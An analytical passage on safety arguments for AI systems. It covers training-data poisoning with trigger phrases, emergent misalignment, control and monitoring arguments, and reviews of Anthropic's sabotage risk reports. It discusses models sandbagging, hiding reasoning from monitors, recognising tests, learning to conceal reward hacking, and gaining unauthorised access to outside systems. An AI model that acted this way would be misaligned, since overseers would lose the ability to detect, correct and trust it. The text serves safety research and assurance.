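Souly and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added a small number of documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest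 model's training text.

The result means that inspection gets harder as data sets grow. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 bad documents, a developer has to sample about 3/250, or 1.2 per cent, of the collection at random. That is 1.2 million documents out of 100 million, or 24 million out of 2 billion, and the inspector would still have to recognise the bad document. Ordinary tests would also miss the effect on the model, because they would not contain the trigger phrase.

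The experiment is limited evidence about misalignment. Gibberish is simple and easy to measure, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents or fail to appear. The largest model was also much smaller than current frontier models. The result does give engineers a more accurate rule, because the number of bad documents predicted the outcome much better than their share of the data did. Rules like this could eventually support a sensitivity analysis of training data, but developers would need a separate rule for each kind of behaviour they want to prevent.

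### Ordinary software does not wear out either

Fault trees came from hardware engineering, where parts break at rates that engineers can measure. Software has no such parts, but engineers still write safety cases for it, so the lack of separate parts in a training process might be a problem they already know how to solve.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes random hardware failures, such as radiation damage to an electronic component, from software failures, which are systematic. For example, two parts of a program may change the same stored value, and the result is wrong whenever they do so in a particular order. The fault will recur until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that techniques based on random component failures, including fault trees, are unsuitable for AI systems.

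That conclusion is too broad. Even if the train's detector misses a certain kind of snow-covered branch every time, a fault tree can include the rate at which the train meets such branches. Khlaaf argues more convincingly that developers cannot use such a rate to identify the design problem that causes the misses. If they know only that the detector misses 1 obstacle in 10 in snow, they cannot tell whether to change the images, the labels or the loss function.

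Software engineers deal with systematic failures by dividing the requirements instead of estimating how often each part breaks. Researchers at the University of York summarised good practice in the "4+1" software safety principles:

- Safety requirements must address the software's contribution to the system's hazards.
- The intent of those requirements must survive as engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
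- The software must satisfy the requirements.
- Engineers must identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that design decisions introduce.
- The confidence in all of this must be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk (the "+1").

Learning makes code coverage less useful as evidence of what a program does. *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software* (Lennon and Ashmore, 2017) explains that in conventional development, engineers refine the requirements step by step into source code, then measure how much of that code the tests have covered. This assumes that the structure of the code governs what the program does. But developers can train the same generic neural network code to perform two very different functions, so testing every line would reveal little about either function.

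For the train, engineers can break down the requirements as far as the camera detector's miss rate and, with AMLAS, set further requirements for the data. But they cannot divide the miss-rate requirement among the weights, and meeting every data requirement does not guarantee the miss rate. Developers can still apply the other principles by deriving a requirement from a hazard, testing whether the model meets it, and demanding stronger evidence for more dangerous uses. They can also look for hazardous behaviour, although the fine-tuning experiments suggest that it may appear far from the part of the training that introduced it.

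Reviewers can therefore divide the claims about a model as they would for conventional software, down to the requirements on the model itself. But the comparison with software gives them no way to trace those requirements to parts of the implementation, which reviewers of conventional software do to find and correct a fault.

### Dividing the pipeline by stage

Burton's causal model traces a system's failures back through the trained model to its development. A limitation in development, such as unsuitable training data, causes an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs then trigger the insufficiency and produce an error, which becomes a failure of the system if later processing does not catch it.

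Burton applies this to pedestrian detection. A detector may misclassify objects because it has not learned to generalise, and he suggests a more balanced training set to address this. It may also give unreliable confidence values, which developers can correct by rescaling its outputs after training. If it misses pedestrians because it has not generalised well, the car can compare its output with data from other sensors. If chance patterns in its training images lead it to report pedestrians who are not there, plausibility checks on its output may catch the mistake.

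Engineers can put numbers on the later stages of this chain. Suppose every error belongs to one class k, the model makes errors of that class at rate eₖ, and later checks catch a fraction dₖ of them. The remaining error rate is:

Σₖ eₖ(1 − dₖ)

A detector might miss 8 obstacles in 1,000 because of poor generalisation and 2 because of image noise. If one check catches 75 per cent of the generalisation misses and another catches half of the noise misses, 3 misses in 1,000 remain. The effect of a failed assumption about one check is then easy to trace. If the generalisation check catches nothing, the rate rises to 9 in 1,000.

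The earlier stages have no such formula. A developer may know that the training images are unbalanced and that the detector generalises poorly, without knowing how many misses a better balance would prevent. Burton says that engineers will have to establish these links through judgement and statistical experiments. He developed the model for systems that learn from labelled examples, whereas language models go through several kinds of training in succession.

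Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the model's outputs. A hazard contribution mode is a way a learned component can help put the whole system in a dangerous state. The paper distinguishes outputs by whether developers expected that performance and whether the output was accurate. In the table, the example for unexpected errors comes from the invented train, and the others come from the paper.

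| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly locates lane markings, but they are old markings that roadworks have made invalid. |
| Expected with error | A car's estimate of the distance to the lane boundary is too high, so a steering correction takes it out of its lane. |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone chooses the manoeuvre that its training rewarded and banks left, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. |
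| Unexpected with error | The train's detector misses a branch in snow, a condition that its developers never tested. |

This classification covers accidents that a list of component failures would leave out, because an output's accuracy does not determine whether it is dangerous. It also helps engineers choose protections. Smith and colleagues think developers will manage the expected modes largely through prevention, and will rely more on detection and recovery during operation for the unexpected ones.

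Both methods divide the training process into stages or its results into types. This helps organise a search for causes, and it may be enough for a narrow detector whose developers know what sort of errors to expect. But one fault in the data can contribute to several failure modes at once. In hindsight, the fine-tuning experiment fits Burton's chain well, with the flawed code examples as the cause and broad misalignment as the insufficiency, but few developers would have predicted that link before the experiment.

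### Dividing the system around the model

Engineers can also leave the model whole and divide the system around it. This follows the dependability perspective in safety engineering, which is to trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can build and check by conventional methods.

The model can then appear in a fault tree as a single event with a probability of 1. If a guard works independently of the model, then:

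P(harm) ≤ P(the guard fails when the model misbehaves)

The bound holds no matter what is wrong with the training data, so it is the most complete answer to the problem that training does not divide into parts that fail separately. But it covers only the harms that the guard can prevent.

Suppose a company uses a language model to write software. A conventional firewall can restrict the model to a list of permitted addresses, and engineers can specify and test that rule exactly without understanding the model. But the model may also write code with a hidden security flaw. A guard against this has to recognise flawed code, and the best available guard may be another language model. If both models learned from the same flawed examples, they may overlook the same flaws. The training data is then a common cause of both failures, and the company again needs to know how the data affected the models.

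The guard's failure rate must also come from tests against an adversary, because random errors may never reach a gap that a misaligned model would look for.

Dividing the system works best when its use is narrow. Khlaaf recommends that developers define the operating conditions for each use of a general model, because it has too many possible applications for them to assess its overall risk. Hazard analysis of the surrounding system can also help. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points out that hazards can arise from events and interactions around a model, which engineers can study without knowing what happens inside it.

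### Looking for parts inside the model

The weights might have a structure that engineers can use. Interpretability researchers try to find it by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

Emergent misalignment has provided some of the best evidence for such structure. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared the activations behind aligned and misaligned answers and found a direction that separated them. Removing it from the activations greatly reduced misaligned behaviour, even in models trained on a different kind of bad advice. The OpenAI team found a similar internal feature, which it associated with a "toxic persona" and could use to predict whether a model would be misaligned.

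These results are a step towards dividing a model into parts. A developer could monitor the feature during training and investigate when it becomes more active, without having to trace the change to particular documents. The feature may also explain why flawed code and bad medical advice have similar effects, since both could strengthen the same internal pattern.

A fault tree, however, needs all the important ways in which the model can fail, with a probability for each. In both studies, researchers looked for the pattern after they had seen the misbehaviour, and they could not show that a model without it was free of other problems. Methods that trace a model's reasoning in more detail also leave much unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts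 they tried.

UK AISI's alignment team, which published its own agenda in 2025, is unsure whether this kind of research will scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models. It suggests a narrower goal called eliciting bad contexts, or finding the inputs that would make a model behave badly. Success would not divide the model into parts, but it would make hidden failures visible to the people who have to estimate them, which would address a condition that the trigger experiments violated.

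### Repeating the training run

The most direct way to learn what a batch of data did is to train the model again without it. This is called an ablation, and it takes the place of a component test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method on models with 6.9 billion weights, training some from scratch on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training. A developer could reasonably use such an experiment to support a claim about a filter's effect, but the claim would have to be narrow, because the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

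Ablations can show that training data is more divisible than the argument suggests. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers, each on a different random part of a data set. A simple weighted sum over the examples used to train a classifier could predict its output on a given image quite well, so most interactions between examples were evidently small for these classifiers. However, this result is about typical outputs, and a safety case is often concerned with rare ones.

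Nobody could train a frontier model enough times to test how slices of its training data interact. If 20 slices do not interact, a developer can test them with 21 runs, one on all the data and 20 that each leave out one slice. Testing every pair as well brings the total to 211. Identical runs can also end differently, so each would need several repetitions to separate the effect of the data from chance. At 10 million dollars a run, doing all 211 runs five times would cost more than 10 billion dollars.

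Influence functions offer a cheaper approximation. They estimate how the loss on a test input would change if one training example z were missing:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and the two gradients measure how the losses on the test input and the training example change with the weights. The matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Because H depends on all the data, even the estimate for a single example depends on the others. The approximation is also meant for small changes, so adding up the estimates for thousands of examples can miss their interactions. AISI lists reliable attribution to groups of data as an open problem, including how to find the smallest set of data whose removal would suppress a harmful capability.

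Developers can save money by running ablations on smaller models, but then they have to assume that the results carry over to larger ones. The poisoning experiment shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose a developer finds that 250 bad documents are enough to corrupt a small model, and assumes that the share of bad data is what matters. The developer would then expect that corrupting a model trained on 20 times as much text takes 5,000 bad documents, but about 250 are still enough. AISI also cites research suggesting that the outcome of training may be apparent early. If so, developers could stop many of the comparison runs early, but they would have to assume that nothing important changes later.

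### Dividing only the claim

A safety argument can have separate parts even if the training process does not. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a model trained by a game in which AI systems argue with each other, and the winning strategy is meant to be giving correct answers. The sketch divides its safety claim into four:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium of the game, in which neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
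2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

Different researchers can work on different claims, which is one of UK AISI's reasons for using safety case sketches to organise its research. Game theorists can study the error rate at equilibrium without knowing how anyone will train the model. But the claim that training has come close to equilibrium concerns the whole training run and every example in it. If that claim is false, a proof about the equilibrium may still be correct, but it does not apply to this model.

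Inferring harm from an error rate also needs care. Standard learning theory treats errors as if they occurred at random among the inputs, but UK AISI warns that an advanced model might choose where to make them. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make 1,000 mistakes in a million answers. Most might be trivial if they fell at random, but a misaligned model could save them for the cases where they would do the most damage. The team says developers are still far from being able to make a safety case of this kind.

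### After a fault in the training data

These approaches differ in practice when a developer discovers a fault after training. Suppose a supplier's 6,000 coding examples turn out to contain undisclosed security flaws, and the model trained on them is already in use.

| What the developer divides | What the developer can do | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The process, by stage | Find which model versions used the examples and look for the types of error they might cause | How large the effect was, and whether it spread to other behaviour |
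| The process, by retraining | Compare the model with one trained without the examples | Effects that are rare, hidden or due to chance differences between runs |
| The system | Assume that the model may misbehave in any way and rely on the guards | Harms that the guards were not built to prevent |
| The model | Check whether internal features linked to misalignment have become more active | Problems with no known internal feature |
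| The claim | Mark every claim that relied on sound data as unsupported | Whether those claims are still true |

Dividing the system would usually be enough for the train. The harm is a collision, and the engineers can calculate how often the lidar and the brake would prevent one even if the camera's detector had learned nothing useful. A general-purpose language model can cause many kinds of harm, and no set of simple guards covers them all. Its developer should restrict the model to tasks where the guards are adequate, then test it well beyond programming, since broad misalignment might not show in the code it writes. If the model is too important to restrict for long, retraining it without the flawed examples may be worthwhile.

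## Safety arguments for frontier models and the claims they depend on

A developer who finds flawed examples in a model's training data has to mark every claim that relied on sound data as unsupported. How much of the safety argument is left depends on what else supports it. In 2024 the published arguments for frontier models relied mainly on things the models could not do. Frontier models can now do many of those things, so developers have had to find other support.

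### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of safety argument in a 2024 framework that Habli and colleagues later adapted. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause one and relies on restrictions such as monitoring and limited access to prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even if it could do great harm. Deference arguments are for AI systems far more capable than people, where the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that it has good reason to trust.

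Arguments from inability were the natural place to start because a developer can test what a model can do without knowing its aims. A model that cannot carry out an attack is also safe in that respect whether the danger comes from a criminal user or the model itself. But the argument applies only up to some level of capability, and AI companies devote most of their effort to making models more capable.

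### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer begins with risk models, which describe who might attack what and how the AI model could help. It uses these to derive proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for parts of a real attack. It then decides how to test the model on these tasks and reports the results. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that the model lacks the abilities that would make the risk unacceptable.

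An argument of this form needs at least six assumptions.

| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The risk models include every important route to serious harm. | Someone uses the model for a kind of attack that is not on the list. |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real attacks. | The tasks test the wrong skills, or are harder than the attacks. |
| The testers got the best performance out of the model. | Users find better tools or spend more on each attempt. |
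| The model tried to succeed. | The model deliberately did worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. |
| The result stays valid after release. | Further training or new software makes the model more capable. |
| The model fails the tasks. | The model passes them. |

The central assumption is that the model fails, since the other five only concern what a failure means. The template assumes this about the kind of model the developer will have, but in a completed case the developer would support it with test results, making it a subclaim.

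That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer holds. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by AISI on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. AISI had hardened this network and had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was 168 dollars.

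AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack. Even so, the tests can't support an inability argument, which needs evidence that a model can't do such things, because the models passed them. The claim that the released product poses no unacceptable risk may still be true, because its safeguards may block dangerous requests. But OpenAI would have to support that claim with a control argument, which depends on assumptions about the safeguards that an inability argument doesn't need.

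### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic tried a broader kind of argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. They called it a risk report because it estimates the level of risk, whereas a safety case argues that the risk is below a level set in advance.

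The report from Anthropic (2025) covers sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4. Three general claims support the conclusion:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
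2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next, although it may still act badly in rare, isolated situations.

Anthropic based the claim about complex tasks on test results, the model's frequent errors in ordinary use and the similar record of earlier models. For the claim about hiding, it added three tests of whether the model could do something harmful without a monitor noticing. Opus 4 did poorly on these tests, but Anthropic was not very confident that it had drawn out the model's best performance. The evidence about goals came from monitoring and an alignment audit, which included well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of conversation with the model.

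These claims also support one another. Anthropic thought Opus 4 could not hide complex plans, partly because it was bad at complex tasks in general. Anthropic trusted the audit partly because concealing goals through hundreds of simulated situations would have taken more reliability than Opus 4 had. If Opus 4 were better at complex tasks than Anthropic thought, the claim about hiding plans would lose one of its three reasons and the audit would be less convincing, though that claim and the audit's findings might still be correct.

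Anthropic then examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research and influence over government decisions, and rated the factors that made each less likely. It also listed the claims that could plausibly become invalid, with an example of what would undermine each. The table gives some of these claims.

| Claim that the conclusion relies on | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
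| The model has no new abilities that would make the audit unreliable. | A new model reasons better than Opus 4 by at least three months of progress at the early 2025 rate. |
| Progress is gradual. | A new model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one that the report covers. |
| Many forms of monitoring show how the model behaves. | The model works in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. |
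| People take part in all critical safety and security research. | The model does nearly all the work in one area, and no expert regularly reviews it closely enough. |
| The audit can detect dangerous goals in a model this capable. | A model that has passed an audit attempts something unexpected and seriously misaligned. |

The report is more precise than most safety arguments about when it stops applying. Anthropic decided that the report also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, two newer models the company had released before publishing it.

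### METR's review of the pilot

Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the pilot and gave it material left out of the public version. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion for each of the nine pathways, but only "mostly" with the claims about hiding and about goals. Its main objection was that a model might recognise a test, or hide a misaligned goal, without complex reasoning. The claim about hiding covered only complex tasks, so it did not rule this out.

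They also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. For the claim about hiding, for example, they wanted to know which of the three reasons mattered most. Without such a sensitivity analysis, a reader who learns that a piece of evidence is wrong cannot tell whether the conclusion depends on it.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each assumption on its own list, which it called an assurance checklist. Several concerned the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reviewers can learn a lot from this text, but less if training has discouraged the model from writing down anything that looks bad. Anthropic first replied that its training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.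 It attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication and revised parts of the report.

The checklist had therefore revealed a false assumption that the company itself had made about the training process. METR thought the problem weakened the claim about hiding. It still accepted the overall conclusion, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage, a point covered by the separate claim about complex tasks.

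### What happened to the claim about complex tasks

By June 2026 the claim about tens of minutes was out of date. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) noted that AI agents could recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. The claim may well have been true of Opus 4, and no later result refutes it, but no developer could make it about the leading models of 2026.

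Anthropic had already rebuilt its argument in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The argument starts from prior expectations based on earlier models, training incentives and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models on purpose. It then turns to the results of the alignment assessment, and finally to the claim that the model could not undermine that assessment. "Limited reliability on complex tasks" is now only one reason for this last claim. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the same two claims. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and found its evidence generally clear, but wanted more analysis in places.

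In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview went further and examined several narrower abilities, including opaque reasoning (reasoning that people cannot read), keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low.

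The narrower claim can remain true for much longer, since a model may do weeks of programming and still be bad at hiding information, but it is harder to support. Anyone who used Opus 4 for a long task could see it make mistakes, so thousands of people were in effect testing the old claim every day. Evidence about a model's ability to hide something comes mainly from tests that researchers design for the purpose, or from cases where the model tries and fails.

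### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains the most developed version of the argument. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. The part on misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight numbered claims.

Anthropic divides the expected harm by how it might arise. It considers eight pathways, the same as in 2025 except that it drops leaks of the company's own information. In the pilot, Anthropic had called leaks the pathway most likely to lead to a significant incident, but expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the others. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, covers harm through any other pathway. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

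The rest of the harm comes from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has already observed. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three factors, which in simplified notation gives:

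H = Σₖ Pₖ × Dₖ × Mₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the model has misalignment of kind k, Dₖ is the harm expected from it if nobody intervenes, and Mₖ is the chance that Anthropic's mitigations fail to prevent that harm. Anthropic rates these factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Is it present? | Harm without mitigation | Chance that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
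| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Unlikely (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

The row for pervasive misalignment has the weakest protection. Anthropic doesn't argue that the harm would be small, and it considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" to work. The product is low mainly because of Claim 3, so this part of the argument comes close to having a single point of failure.

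### When an absence of evidence counts as evidence

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. It is not in the table because it doesn't give a value for any factor. Most of the other claims depend on it, because Anthropic repeatedly argues that it has looked for some kind of misalignment, found none, and can therefore treat that misalignment as unlikely. This inference is sound only if the search would probably have found the misalignment if it existed.

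An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer gives a new model a 5 per cent chance of severe pervasive misalignment before any tests. If the model can't hide it, the tests find it 95 per cent of the time, and they never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of misalignment is:

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0026

The probability of misalignment has fallen from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. If the model can hide misalignment so well that the tests would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the same clean result leaves the probability at 4.5 per cent, hardly less than before the tests. A developer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Claim 1 is false should therefore put the probability of misalignment at about 0.7 per cent. Two thirds of that comes from the possibility that the model can hide its misalignment, so better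 evidence for Claim 1 would be more useful than another round of the same tests.

The next table traces what happens to the other seven claims if Claim 1 is false.

| Claim | Effect if models have strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | Anthropic's observations still stand, but the behaviour it has seen may not be the worst. |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | The claim loses most of its support, which consists largely of searches that found nothing. |
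| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. | The claim loses similar support, which was weaker to begin with because rare behaviour is harder to find. |
| 5. Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated. | The claim weakens most for use inside Anthropic, where mitigation depends on detection. |
| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. | Little remains of a claim that Anthropic made with low confidence. |
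| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient. | The list of pathways is unaffected, but the case that each is unlikely or would come to light is weaker. |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. | The claim weakens least, because it also relies on people having little motive to do this. |

The argument for Claim 5 shows the dependence clearly. For most harm that could start inside the company and that people could still reverse, Anthropic reasons in four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where there is monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then respond. If the monitoring catches each attempt with probability d, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of n is:

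1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If a model makes ten attempts and each has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is about 97 per cent. If the chance per attempt is only 1 per cent, the chance of catching at least one is below 10 per cent. Both figures assume that each attempt is caught or missed independently of the others, which is doubtful because whatever let the model escape notice once would probably work again.

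For unknown pervasive misalignment, two of the multiplied factors rise together if Claim 1 fails, just as snow affected both of the train's detectors. In the invented example, the probability of misalignment rises about seventeenfold, from 0.26 to 4.5 per cent. If the chance that mitigation fails also rises from 30 to 90 per cent, the expected harm increases about fiftyfold. Someone who changed only one factor at a time would miss most of this increase.

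Some of the case would still hold. Anthropic expects customers to give the models less work and less freedom than its own staff do, which would be true whatever the models can hide. Under Claim 4, Anthropic also counts how many things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe, and judges that current models could not manage it. This is another inability argument, and it too tends to stop holding as models become more capable. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which would be worth very little if Claim 1 were false.

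### The claim about training processes

Claim 3 rests on four subclaims. Claim 3.3 is that the specific training processes behind these models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown pervasive misalignment. Only this subclaim addresses the training process directly, but the other three also depend on assumptions about training.

| Subclaim | Anthropic's rating of misalignment | Main reason | Assumption about training |
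|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Earlier models | Unlikely | Anthropic has not found severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models. | The new models went through similar training. |
| 3.2 Deliberate experiments | Somewhat unlikely | When Anthropic trained models to be pervasively misaligned, their behaviour was easy to notice. | Ordinary training does not produce a subtler form. |
| 3.3 Specific training processes | Somewhat unlikely | A model is very unlikely to misbehave in use if nothing similar appeared in training. | Training gave the misalignment enough chances to appear. |
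| 3.4 Alignment assessment | Unlikely | Anthropic stress-tested its assessment, which gave misalignment many chances to show. | Training did not teach the model to do well on the assessment itself. |

Claim 3.3 uses the phrase "somewhat unlikely", which is much weaker than the "very unlikely" of Claim 3. But its scope is broader than that of the other three subclaims, which concern severe pervasive misalignment. Claim 3.3 omits "severe", so it also covers mild forms, which are more likely to exist and harder to notice.

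Claim 3.3 also treats training as a whole. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview describes checks on parts of the process: evaluations of the training environments, monitoring of the training data, and attempts to find weaknesses in the monitoring of reinforcement learning. These checks can reveal a badly designed environment or a bad batch of data. But a model can still be unsound when each part of its training is sound, so Anthropic has to judge the overall process separately.

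The reasoning behind Claim 3.3 is plausible for pervasive misalignment, because frontier training covers many kinds of tasks and a problem that affects behaviour nearly everywhere should have appeared in some of them. Experiments on emergent misalignment partly support this reasoning. When MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model that went on to sabotage research code, its cheating was visible during training, so an attentive developer would have had a warning. The experiment by Betley and colleagues with flawed code gives less support, because the training consisted only of programming and would not have shown what the model had come to say about other subjects. Their model with a trigger phrase is not a counterexample, since misalignment that appears only after a trigger is context-dependent and belongs under Claim 4.

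The evidence from training also depends on Claim 1, because a developer can only count the misbehaviour it notices. In 2025, METR raised a related problem about Opus 4, which had sometimes cheated on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught. METR thought this might have taught the model to be more careful about revealing such behaviour, and that Anthropic had overstated its evidence to the contrary. If the model did learn this, a decline in visible cheating could mean either that it cheated less or that the training record captured less of its cheating.

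How much Claim 3.3 contributes depends on how much evidence the four subclaims share. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with even odds, and that "unlikely" means 20 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" means 30 per cent. If the four lines of evidence are independent, together they reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1 per cent, which fits the description "very unlikely". Without Claim 3.3 it would be 2.6 per cent. If all four repeat the same information, the probability stays at 20 per cent and Claim 3.3 adds nothing. The four lines probably overlap in part, because they share both Claim 1 and a set of assumptions about how Anthropic trains its models.

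Suppose Anthropic discovers that a supplier's coding examples contained hidden flaws. If only the newest model was trained on them, Claim 3.3 loses its support, and Claim 3.1 weakens too because the model's training was less similar to that of earlier models than Anthropic had thought. If earlier models were trained on the same examples and have behaved well for a year, Claim 3.1 offers some reason to think the flaws did little harm, but only if Claim 1 holds. In both cases, the safety argument depends much more on the alignment assessment.

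Claim 3.4 assumes that a company's training has not simply taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether this has happened. The answer again depends on how the models were trained.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the security blog ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The change is hard to interpret because neither term has a number attached, but it shows that the company was willing to revise its earlier conclusion. Anthropic also became less confident in Claim 3.2 after a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it published *An alignment assessment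 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), about four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

The August report lists four limitations, and each one affects identifiable claims:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would make Claim 1 false.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models would then be a poor guide, which undermines Claim 3.1.
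- The models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case the alignment assessment behind Claim 3.4 would be less informative.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, contrary to Claim 4.

Anthropic adds that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. These admissions show a reviewer where the argument is most likely to fail. But admitting that Claim 1 might be false does not reduce the number of claims that rely on it.

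Three researchers at METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

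Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weaker monitoring matters for Claims 5 and 6, and for every claim that relies on a lack of reported incidents as evidence of safety.

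METR had similar doubts about another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, then published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

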